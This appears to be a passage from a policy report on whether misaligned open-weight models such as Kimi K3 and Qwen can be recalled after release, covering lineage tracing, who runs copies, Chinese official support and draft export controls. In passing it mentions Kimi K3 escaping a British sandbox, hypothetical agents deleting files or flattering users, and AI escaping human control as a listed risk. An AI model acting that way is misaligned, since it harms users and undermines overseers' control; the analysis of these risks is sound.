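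The methods have other gaps. Casper and colleagues note that most work on tracing ancestry assumes a single parent, although merged models have several. Zhang and colleagues included merged models, but the largest model in their test had 14 billion weights. Nobody in these studies tried to hide a model's origin. That omission matters less for a recall over misalignment than for catching someone who has copied a model against its licence, because most people with a misaligned model have no reason to hide its origin.

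A developer could make the search easier by putting a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model, into the weights before release. Casper and colleagues report that quantisation, further training and merging can make watermarks undetectable. They also found no mention of tracing methods in the technical documents of ten widely used model families from 2025, which included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 as well as models from American developers such as Google and OpenAI. A developer may use a watermark without saying so, but then nobody else can use it to find faulty copies.

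### Kimi K3 and a small Qwen model

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's Kimi website. Qwen3-0.6B, one of Alibaba's smallest models, has about 752 million and takes up about 1.5 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits easily on an ordinary laptop. K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, about a thousand times as much, even though Moonshot stores most of its weights at lower precision.

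According to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, K3 is far too large for an ordinary PC, and cloud providers and larger companies will probably be the first to offer it at scale. GMI Cloud, which rents out AI hardware, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running K3 as a service. GMI Cloud profits when customers decide they need a lot of hardware. The recommendation is also for serving many users, so one user could manage with fewer chips.

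*Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, an enthusiast's post on Hugging Face, proposes running Kimi K3 on a second-hand server with a lot of ordinary memory. This is plausible because K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights at a time. Private copies are therefore possible, but few people will build such a machine, and those who do are likely to follow news about the model.

Qwen3-0.6B is at the other extreme. People had downloaded it 108 million times by May 2026, more than any other model with under a billion weights on Lambert and Brand's list. Some of those downloads come from automated tests, but the model can also run inside a phone app or a small company's website, where users would never see its name.

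The number of companies hosting K3 is harder to establish. GMI Cloud counted nine companies offering the earlier Kimi K2.6 as a ready-made service. Moonshot could easily contact nine companies, and it can directly correct the models it runs on its own service. But some customers rent machines and install the model themselves, and Vultr, another cloud company, publishes instructions for doing this with K3. The customer then chooses the weights, and the cloud company may not know which model is running on its hardware. So even if K3 runs almost entirely in large data centres, many different customers could control the copies.

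Given the cost of the hardware, it is reasonable to guess that a few hosts handle most of K3's use. OpenRouter's figures can't confirm or refute this, because Lambert and Brand break them down by the developer of each model, not by the host that runs it.

### How much use a recall could reach

The earlier formula for the residual share treated all holders alike. A more realistic version divides the model's use among hosts, company servers and private machines, and gives each group its own compliance rate, the fraction of its use that moves to the corrected version. If *s* is a group's share of all use and *c* is its compliance rate, a recall covers the sum of *s* × *c* over the three groups. The residual share is 1 minus that sum.

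The numbers below are invented for illustration. The large model represents one like Kimi K3, and the small model represents one like Qwen3-0.6B. Compliance rates are the same for both, so the whole difference comes from who runs each model.

| Who runs the model | Compliance | Large model: share of use | Large model: corrected | Small model: share of use | Small model: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
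| Hosts | 95% | 60% | 57% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Company servers | 60% | 25% | 15% | 30% | 18% |
| Private machines | 10% | 15% | 1.5% | 60% | 6% |
| **All use** | | **100%** | **73.5%** | **100%** | **33.5%** |
| **Residual share** | | | **26.5%** | | **66.5%** |

On these assumptions, a recall corrects almost three quarters of the large model's use and only a third of the small one's. The claim that a recall achieves nothing would then be too strong even for the small model.

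How much of the large model's use a recall covers depends mostly on the hosts. If only half of the hosted use moved to the corrected version, the recall would cover 46.5% of all use. For the small model, private owners matter most. If update prompts from the makers of popular programs for running models raised private compliance from 10% to 40%, coverage would rise from 33.5% to 51.5%. The same change would add only 4.5 percentage points for the large model.

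Some evidence suggests that hosted use can shift quickly. Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of the open-model text on OpenRouter in January 2025 but had dropped out of its monthly top ten by August. Their share of new derivatives held up much better, at about 10%. Hosted customers can apparently switch models easily, while people who build on the weights keep using older ones. But the OpenRouter customers left Llama because they preferred other models. If customers preferred the faulty version to the corrected one, they could just as easily move to a host that still offered it, and the recall would cover less than the table suggests.

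A developer can do little to compel compliance. It could require users in its licence to stop using withdrawn versions, but Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models had permissive open-source licences. They argue that the broad rights granted by such a licence legally rule out later restrictions on use. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' description pages and licences don't mention it, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that users never had to accept. A custom licence would strengthen the developer's position, but it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, and the developer would still have to find out who was breaking the terms.

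The large model's advantage may also fade as its abilities spread to smaller ones. DeepSeek used answers from R1, which has 671 billion weights, to train a Qwen model with 32 billion, small enough to run on a single powerful workstation. By May 2026 the smaller model had been downloaded 24.7 million times and R1 24.8 million times. If R1 had a fault that showed in its answers, the smaller model could have learned it, and replacing R1 at every host would not correct copies of the smaller model.

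## How Chinese officials encourage open-weight release

The argument against Chinese official support starts from the claim that it increases the number, capability or reach of open-weight releases. Officials can support a release by allowing it when they could have stopped it, praising open release as good for China or the world, giving material help (money, computing power or customers), or ordering a company to publish. Permission and praise are easy to document. Officials do give material help, but little of it depends on a company publishing its weights, and the evidence suggests there is no general order to publish.

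### Permission

The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, by law or other means. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. This seems right, though it is weak evidence of how they would judge a more capable model.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports one explanation, from a senior engineer at Z.ai, for why officials permit open-weight release. According to the engineer, few people have enough computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which does, already has stronger models. Z.ai benefits from this permission. The explanation also covers only misuse by enemies, and gives no reason to tolerate a misaligned model that Chinese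 companies and public bodies run themselves.

Webster doubts that officials might fear dissidents using open models against the Communist Party, because anyone trying to reach large numbers of people online in China has to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI. He thinks it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would change officials' minds about open models, but evidently this had not happened by August 2026.

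### Praise in plans and speeches

Chinese officials praised open source before today's language models existed. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to China's 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters meant sharing software and technical advances in general. In its 14th Five-Year Plan of March 2021, the government promised to support open-source communities for digital technologies and to improve the law on open-source intellectual property.

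Accounts of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, disagree on whether it supports open-source AI. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, an April 2026 analysis, quotes a line about promoting "open-source system construction" and notes that the line has no connection to AI. Tech Jacks Solutions' *China's 15th Five-Year Plan Embeds AI Across Its Entire Economy* reports that the draft, released a week before the vote, explicitly backed open-source AI communities. The two may refer to different passages, or the wording may have changed. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary, calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

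Five-year plans require little of companies. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China’s New Five-Year Plan*, they now work as high-level roadmaps, and in 2006 the government changed the Chinese word for "plan" to one that suggests guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes the latest one as a framework for more specific policies. An official can cite the plan's line on open source when setting up a programme, but a company that keeps its weights private does not break the plan.

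The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, gave more detail in its August 2025 document on "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through the economy. It promised to support open-source communities and to set up "evaluation and incentive mechanisms for open-source AI contributions". It encouraged universities to give students course credit for such contributions and to count them in academics' records. In a passage on international cooperation, it also promised to treat AI as "an international public good" and to "push for AI technologies to be open-source and accessible".

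Government bodies are responsible for these tasks. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, coordinates the initiative, and ministries and local governments carry it out according to local conditions. The State Council set targets for AI devices and software agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It set no numerical target for open-source models and did not require any company to publish weights.

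Related documents are just as general. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, available in English from CSET, sets the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. *China to Enhance IP Protection Rules on AI by 2030* (An, 2026) reports that the State Council called in July 2026 for research on rules for open-source intellectual property agreements. New rules on licences could eventually matter for recall, but research is only an early step toward them.

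China's president, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech titled *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. In the first of its four "observations", Xi (2026) urged his audience to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, he called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) presented the speech as a vow to challenge American dominance by releasing open models, but Xi's text is more guarded than that.

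Webster thinks officials want both openness and security and have not decided how to balance them. He also notes that Xi calls for better measures "to forestall loss of control" at the end of the speech. The word "control" has a wider meaning in Chinese politics than keeping an AI system from going rogue, but Webster thinks it covers that too. So if the speech counts as official backing for open weights, it also backs keeping AI correctable.

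Xi made several concrete promises to developing countries, none of which involves publishing a model: 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with bodies such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

He also welcomed the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier, according to Geopolitechs. WAICO has 29 founding members and is based in Shanghai. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, through which China offered developing countries finance, and argue that WAICO mainly offers access to models. They mention an eight-point action plan from the NDRC, but they do not report that the plan or WAICO requires any Chinese developer to publish its models. They say developing countries have already benefited because they can download the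 models.

### Material help and instructions

Local governments provide the clearest case of funding tied to openness. Luong reported in March 2026 that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou had invested millions in developing open-source AI. For comparison, the Chinese state has put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian policy institute Takshashila.

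Most other help is available whether or not a company publishes its weights. Kotasthane and colleagues describe provincial government vouchers that cover 20% to 50% of the cost of cloud computing for training models, and mention no restriction to open models. Luong adds that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and that Beijing subsidises what users pay for access to models. A user could spend that subsidy on a closed model. The State Council mentions government funding and procurement in the AI Plus document, but does not reserve either for open models.

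Even so, public bodies have adopted open models. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. They also find that the state has mainly created favourable conditions for open-weight developers and seldom subsidised them directly, though some local governments increasingly help projects that work with open-source communities. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention. Z.ai's investors, by contrast, include state bodies.

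ChinaTalk says more bluntly that money for open-source development "hasn't materialized". Luong reports millions in local funding, and the two accounts probably differ because those sums were too small to matter to a company training a leading model.

There is little sign that Chinese officials order companies to release model weights. Cheung and Wang argue that open release is part of a deliberate national strategy, but they cite no order to publish. Chinese leaders do pressure AI companies on other matters. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026), for example, refers to pressure on laboratories to use domestic hardware. If officials had pressed as hard for open release, it would be hard to explain why ByteDance still keeps its Doubao models closed.

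### Why officials favour open weights

Cheung and Wang identify several official motives, but their evidence comes partly from company founders and legal scholars, whose reasons may differ from those that persuade ministers.

One motive is the shortage of computing power. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much as the United States, which put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang argue that publishing models makes up for some of the missing hardware because developers around the world then improve them. But Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said in an August 2025 interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues that open release does not help improve the base model, though it does help find customers who will build on it. The larger gain may come from Chinese laboratories using one another's work. Luong notes that they can refine each other's models without repeating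 the initial training.

Another version of the computing argument is that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve many customers, so they let others run their models. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this, citing reports of unused capacity at Chinese cloud providers. They also argue that Alibaba, which has the most hardware, publishes the most models, while smaller companies have often tried to charge for access first. Alibaba is an awkward example, however, because it has often kept its best model for its own service, as a company with plenty of hardware would if the theory were right.

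Officials also want to help domestic chipmakers. Nvidia's advantage rests partly on CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Once a model's weights are public, all Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to run the same model well. According to Cheung and Wang, Liang thinks Chinese products are rapidly reducing Nvidia's software advantage, although it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. Helping chipmakers does not strictly require publication, since a laboratory could give its weights to a few of them under contract.

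Of the reasons for encouraging open-weight release, gaining influence in developing countries has the most support in official texts. The State Council mentioned open-source technology and help for the Global South in the same sentence of its AI Plus document. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them.

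### A model that no supplier can cut off

The remaining motive, independence, bears directly on recall. A ministry or bank that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the model, and can lose access at any time. A Chinese closed model would remove the first two problems, but its owner could still end the service. A ministry or bank that has the weights on its own machines can run the model offline and train it on classified data. Cheung and Wang take this reasoning mainly from a June 2026 article by Zhang and a colleague, Xu Lei. They also quote Gu Lingyun, a Beijing academic, who described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" at a May roundtable held by a section of the Supreme People's Court.

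The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows that the worry about losing access is realistic.

But the independence these buyers value also prevents recall. An outsider who cannot disable a ministry's copy for political reasons also cannot disable it if the model is misaligned. A developer that kept the power to switch off a dangerous model could not guarantee that it would never switch off a safe one. Customers would have to trust the developer's judgement, which they can avoid by having the weights.

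Zhang and Xu see it as an advantage that American regulators can hardly block the spread of published Chinese weights. But Chinese regulators would have just as much trouble stopping copies of a faulty model abroad. Some Chinese experts recognise this. Cheung and Wang report that Gu, at the same roundtable, also worried that nobody can recall published weights or trace modified copies.

A bank that wants a fix can still install one, but if its model runs offline, someone has to bring in the new weights by hand. The bank would also have to repeat any training it did on confidential data, probably without the developer's help, since the developer may not be allowed to see the data.

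### The companies' own reasons

Besides official praise, Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their models. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. In a November 2025 interview quoted by Cheung and Wang, Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, said that DeepSeek's R1 had changed the minds of Z.ai's leaders. They saw that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API and from partnerships. Li also said that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don’t accept your API".

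Moonshot's founder, Yang, also changed his position. Kotasthane and colleagues quote him saying in March 2024 that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational, and that companies that were behind might do it to stir things up. After Moonshot published Kimi K2 the next year, he called the decision a mixture of technical belief and market tactics. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, expects free models to increase demand for the company's cloud services. Liang has called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and says that contributing to it earns DeepSeek respect.

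The timing fits these accounts better than it fits a strong state effect. The government had praised open source since 2017, yet Z.ai and Moonshot still kept their main models closed in early 2024, and Baidu kept its own closed until June 2025. The success of R1 explains their change of course better than the policy documents do.

Some companies have since withheld the weights of new models. In April 2026 ChinaTalk reported that Z.ai was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed and that Alibaba was doing the same with two new Qwen models. Baidu had opened older Ernie models but not Ernie 5.0. ChinaTalk attributed these decisions to the companies' need to make money. Chinese press reports cited by Cheung and Wang describe a disagreement inside Alibaba in January 2026 over what was good for the company, in which technical staff wanted to release weights in full and managers gave more importance to income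 from the API.

As large companies, Alibaba and ByteDance could hardly ignore a clear official demand to release weights, yet both keep leading models closed. This suggests that official encouragement is too weak to override a commercial reason to withhold weights, though it could still be decisive when the commercial arguments are evenly balanced. The shift towards closed models was also incomplete, since Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all published the weights of major models in July and August 2026.

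### How much the state adds

Luong links state support to the number of releases. By Epoch AI's count, the number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total grew from 213 to 622. The Chinese total grew much faster in percentage terms, but it started very low, and American developers added more models (409 compared with 305). ChatGPT and R1 also came out in those years, so the figures don't show how much of the growth was due to policy and how much to competition.

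Meinhardt and colleagues call the state's role substantial, but much of their evidence is about the conditions for building good models. Education policy and public research money gave China a large pool of engineers, and the state helped build computing infrastructure. This help makes Chinese models more capable whether or not companies release them. The evidence therefore supports the part of premise 1 about capability, but only for models that companies then choose to release.

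Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that state funding leads to open release less directly. State-controlled banks and investment funds supply cheap capital, which leads too many companies to build similar products. By early 2026, companies had registered 820 language models with the Chinese internet regulator. With so many competitors, prices fall towards zero and a company loses little by giving its weights away. If this is right, the state has caused a good deal of openness without intending to. But it conflicts with ChinaTalk's account that Chinese laboratories close their models because they have far less money than American ones.

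Kotasthane and colleagues also raise the possibility that Beijing noticed a wave of open releases it had not started, saw its diplomatic value and amplified it. This explanation fits the timing best. If it is right, the state has had more effect on how widely people use the models than on the decisions to publish them.

The size of the effect also depends on what Chinese policy is compared with. A ban on open release would have kept most of these models from becoming public, so the difference from a ban is very large. The difference from a government that took no interest is probably much smaller, because companies would still have published for fame, foreign trust and cloud sales. Premise 1 requires only some increase and is probably true on both comparisons. The criticism that China *encourages* uncorrectable models depends on the comparison with an indifferent government, for which the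 evidence is weaker. The comparison with a ban supports only the criticism that China *allows* them, which applies equally to every government that permits open release.

### What support could change after release

Official support could also affect how well a recall works once a model is public, most likely by increasing the number of copies to correct. Subsidies for users and adoption by public bodies probably increase the use of open models, but nobody has measured by how much. If official encouragement raised a model's use by a quarter without changing the mix of users, the residual share would stay the same, but faulty use would also rise by a quarter.

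Meinhardt and colleagues cite Chinese state media reports that local agencies trained DeepSeek's models further with help from technical partners. This is direct evidence that public bodies rely on the models, but how that reliance affects recall has to be inferred, and it could go either way. The agencies would have to repeat the training on corrected weights, and officials might hesitate to interrupt a public service to do it. But the same reports describe a feedback channel between the agencies and DeepSeek's team, which most holders of open weights do not have, and the Chinese government can order its agencies to update. Recall could therefore work better in China's public sector than almost anywhere else.

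That authority does not extend outside China. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and if Qwen turned out to have a serious fault, neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government could make Singapore replace its model.

Embarrassment could also delay a recall, though this is only an inference, with no known case to test it. Officials who have promoted Chinese AI as a public good might not want to admit that a leading model was unsafe. The laboratory might fear displeasing them, especially if they already watch it closely. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports that some DeepSeek executives are under travel restrictions. But Xi's call for early warning and emergency response would give officials a respectable reason to support a recall.

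A company in this position could avoid the embarrassment by publishing the corrected weights as an ordinary upgrade. Holders who regularly install new versions would get the repair, but others would see no urgent reason to switch, because nobody had told them the old version was misaligned.

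## What Chinese authorities can do before and after release

Chinese regulators can order a company to correct or suspend an AI service it runs for the public in China. They have no comparable power over weights that people have already downloaded, least of all abroad. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on some of the most capable models, but the controls would apply only before release.

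### The 2023 rules on generative AI

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other government bodies. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or person that uses generative AI to offer such a service, including through an API.

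Article 14 requires a provider that discovers unlawful content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the fault, for example through further training, and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service for something illegal, the provider must warn that user or limit, suspend or end their access, and must keep records and report the matter. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction. If the provider refuses or the breach is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

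A laboratory that only publishes weights probably falls outside these rules. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering a generative service to the public in China, and a download page does not generate content. Most Chinese laboratories also run a chatbot or an API, however, and the rules apply to them as providers of those services. If Moonshot's chatbot produced unlawful content, Moonshot would have to correct the model behind it, but the measures would not require it to publish the corrected weights.

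Anyone in China who downloads those weights and builds a public service on them also becomes a provider with the same duties. The measures therefore apply separately to each public service that hosts a copy. They do not cover a company that uses a model only internally, or a person who runs one on a laptop.

### Whether misalignment triggers a duty

Unlawful content triggers the duty to stop, retrain and report. A coding assistant that deletes users' files or a chatbot that flatters people may never produce any. Article 4 also requires providers to take effective measures to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable. The CAC could perhaps use this to order a provider to correct a persistently misleading model. But Article 4 does not mention misalignment, and the reporting duty in Article 14 does not cover it.

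China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, apply to organisations that run networks in China and cover damage from software defects as well as attacks. If a misaligned agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with other software) wiped a company's database, the company might have to report it. For incidents above a set level of severity, ordinary operators have four hours to notify the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour.

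Damage triggers the duty to report, whatever the model's tendencies. Kimi K3's escape from a British sandbox would hardly have qualified, since it happened abroad and the model attacked no third party. The duty also falls on the organisation whose network was damaged, which may not know that the model caused the damage. A report could alert regulators to a faulty model, but the reporting rules do not oblige anyone to replace it.

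The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese technical bodies published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, deals with misalignment more directly. It lists AI systems escaping human control as a risk and makes preventing this one of its principles. It also warns that faults in an open foundation model can pass to models built on it, and that open release can make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. But the framework is guidance and carries no penalties, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

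### Orders at home and orders about copies abroad

If Chinese officials decided that a published model was dangerously misaligned, they could do much to limit its use in China. The CAC has a list of many public services through its filing system, and in 2024 it told their operators to display the name and filing number of the model they use. In a recall, this information would help officials find the model's hosts and help users recognise the model. The authorities could press each host to switch to corrected weights, order public bodies to do the same, and tell Alibaba's platform ModelScope to remove the old version.

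Chinese authorities would have more trouble with companies that run the model in-house, because internal use requires no filing. A general order to Chinese businesses might still reach many of them, but owners of private copies could ignore it with little risk of anyone noticing.

Chinese officials have little direct power abroad. Article 20 of the 2023 measures allows the CAC to have a foreign service blocked if it serves people in China and breaks the rules. Blocking protects users in China but leaves the service running for everyone else. To affect copies abroad, officials would have to go through the Chinese developer, which could delete its Hugging Face page and post corrected weights. They would then face the same problem the European Commission would face with a recall request under Article 93. Foreign hosts might replace the model for their own reasons, but they would not have to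 obey a Chinese order.

The value of strong domestic powers depends on how much of a model's use is in China. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of a model's use is in China and an official order raises the corrected share of that use from 60% to 90%. The recall would then cover another 9 percentage points of the model's total use. The gain would be smaller if less of the use were in China.

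### Proposals to sort models before release

Because neither developers nor regulators can track weights after publication, several Chinese scholars want officials to decide beforehand which models companies may publish. Cheung and Wang call this tiered governance. Its general form would let companies release ordinary models freely, require officials to review frontier models, and keep the most sensitive models in China.

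Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a detailed version at the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, according to Cheung and Wang. Under his version, developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would file information with regulators. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Companies would in principle keep core technology that affects national security closed, or open-source it only to a limited extent and under strict control.

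Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a negative list, under which companies may publish anything the list does not prohibit. It would bar the release of weights that someone could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. If officials applied the vulnerability criterion literally, few capable coding models could stay open. By Anthropic's account, even Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7 could write the same software exploit that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

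Both proposals sort models by what people could do with them. A model could be harmless by Huang's criteria and still be badly misaligned. Officials could choose to add tests for misalignment to Chen's security assessment, but the tests would cover only models in the frontier tier.

These proposals come from scholars, but officials have also shown interest in some kind of limits. According to Cheung and Wang, who cite a Reuters report of 7 July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at the meetings also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, which suggests they were at least as worried about losing valuable technology as about faulty models. Late in July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained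 the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience. The talks did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3, a leading model, the same month.

### What Announcement 48 would control

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed restrictions among the AI entries. A company may not export a banned technology, and it needs a licence to export a restricted one.

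The draft would restrict the export of the core technology of certain large models. This includes their weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for making training and operation more efficient. A model would fall under this entry if it met any one of three conditions:

1. Its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it.
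2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which for this purpose are the same as weights.
3. It is at a globally leading level, which the draft defines as ranking in the world's top ten on certain measures.

The training threshold currently matters least. ChinaTalk (2026), in an analysis of the draft, found that no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. The highest estimates were around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Many Chinese models have a very large number of weights but use only a small part of them at a time, which keeps the training count low. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight for every token of text. A model with 95 billion active weights, like Qwen3.8-Max, would therefore reach 10^26 operations only after about 175 trillion tokens:

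10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14

Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, so its successor would need almost five times as much text to reach the threshold.

The size threshold already affects the largest Chinese models. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, lists four Chinese entries above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and two listings of Qwen3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai had none, but ChinaTalk expects their next models to exceed the threshold. A company could stay under it by making its model slightly smaller.

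The ranking condition is the least predictable. The measures include overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide call volume (how often customers send requests to the model), safety performance and training efficiency. ChinaTalk points out that the draft does not name a ranking body, and that existing rankings often differ. A cheap and popular model could qualify through call volume alone. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, specifies that the ranking at the time of export counts. If a laboratory published a new model's weights on launch day, the model might not be ranked yet. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, which by then had come first on a leaderboard for web design code.

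### The separate entry on important data

Some press reports make the draft look narrower than it is. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a restriction on models that were trained on "important data" and also have at least 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. But both law firms treat training on important data as a separate ground for restriction. A company that trained a 2.4-trillion-parameter model entirely on public web pages would therefore need a licence under the draft, but not under the newspaper's version.

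Chinese law classes information as important data if leaking it could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft would restrict models trained on such data, whatever their size. It would exempt a model from this entry if the data were lawfully available to the public. It would also exempt a model if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data, provided that the data had not substantially improved the ability to develop core technologies in its field, the developer had taken the necessary security measures, and the model did not reproduce the data in its output. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a model exempt from this entry may still need a licence because of its size, training or ranking.

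The draft would ban all exports of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category. It would also ban exports of certain AI tools that generate malicious code, and of high-performance agents for use in highly sensitive settings such as defence and central government systems.

### Publishing, selling or running the model

Meeting one of the thresholds would not by itself stop a company from offering its model abroad. The Ministry of Commerce told reporters that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Access through an API does not move the weights, so the draft's controls on model exports would not cover it.

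The ministry proposes automatic licences for open-source releases. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that these exports could go ahead upon registration. The company would still have to register with the ministry before publishing. According to Akin, the ministry has not released all the details. It is unclear on what grounds, if any, officials could refuse a licence.

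The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Together with the automatic licence, this exemption means the draft would restrict a model only until its first publication. A company would need a licence to publish the weights of a new restricted model, but once they were public, nobody would need a licence to export them again. If a company published a model without the required licence, the authorities could probably punish it, but they would not get the copies back.

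The table compares these treatments with the developer's ability to correct a restricted model later.

| How the developer supplies the model | Proposed treatment | Correcting it later |
|---|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Outside the controls on model exports | The developer can change it for all users |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible | The developer can change it for all users |
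| As a lightweight version on phones or computers | Outside the controls on model exports | Depends on whether the product has an update system |
| As weights for a named foreign customer | Export, with a licence | The developer knows whom to ask |
| As weights for anyone to download | Export, with an automatic licence | The developer cannot reach most holders |

Under the ministry's rules, a company that wanted to give its weights to a single foreign bank might face a full licence review, even though it could later call the bank about a fault. A company that gave the same weights to the whole world would get an automatic licence. This makes sense as a way to support open source while keeping some control over private sales of technology, but it gives companies no reason to choose a route that leaves recall possible. Rules designed to keep models correctable would have made open publication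 the hardest route.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the ministry has not defined every form of lightweight deployment. A compressed model inside a phone app may qualify, but handing over the complete original weights probably would not.

### The registration already in force

The licence rules are still a draft, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the proposed list.

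*《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通, lists the main information that companies must give: the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. A company must register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that registration already applies, although the catalogue changes are only proposals.

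The list of cases does not explicitly include open-source release. But a permissive licence lets people abroad use the model, so publication could count as licensing. ChinaTalk found that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. Akin considers the scope of the duty unsettled.

At least two companies seem to have registered such releases. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) quotes a 22 October post by Yuyuan Tantian, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising overseas use". The headline's "approval" may be too strong, because the quoted post mentions completed procedures but no review of the models. The companies finished within six days of the announcement, which would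 leave officials little time to test a model for misalignment. Yuyuan Tantian also belongs to a state broadcaster that was defending the policy.

Registration could help with a later recall only when a laboratory sells weights to named foreign customers, because the ministry will have a record of who received them and could help to warn them. There would be no such record for an open release.

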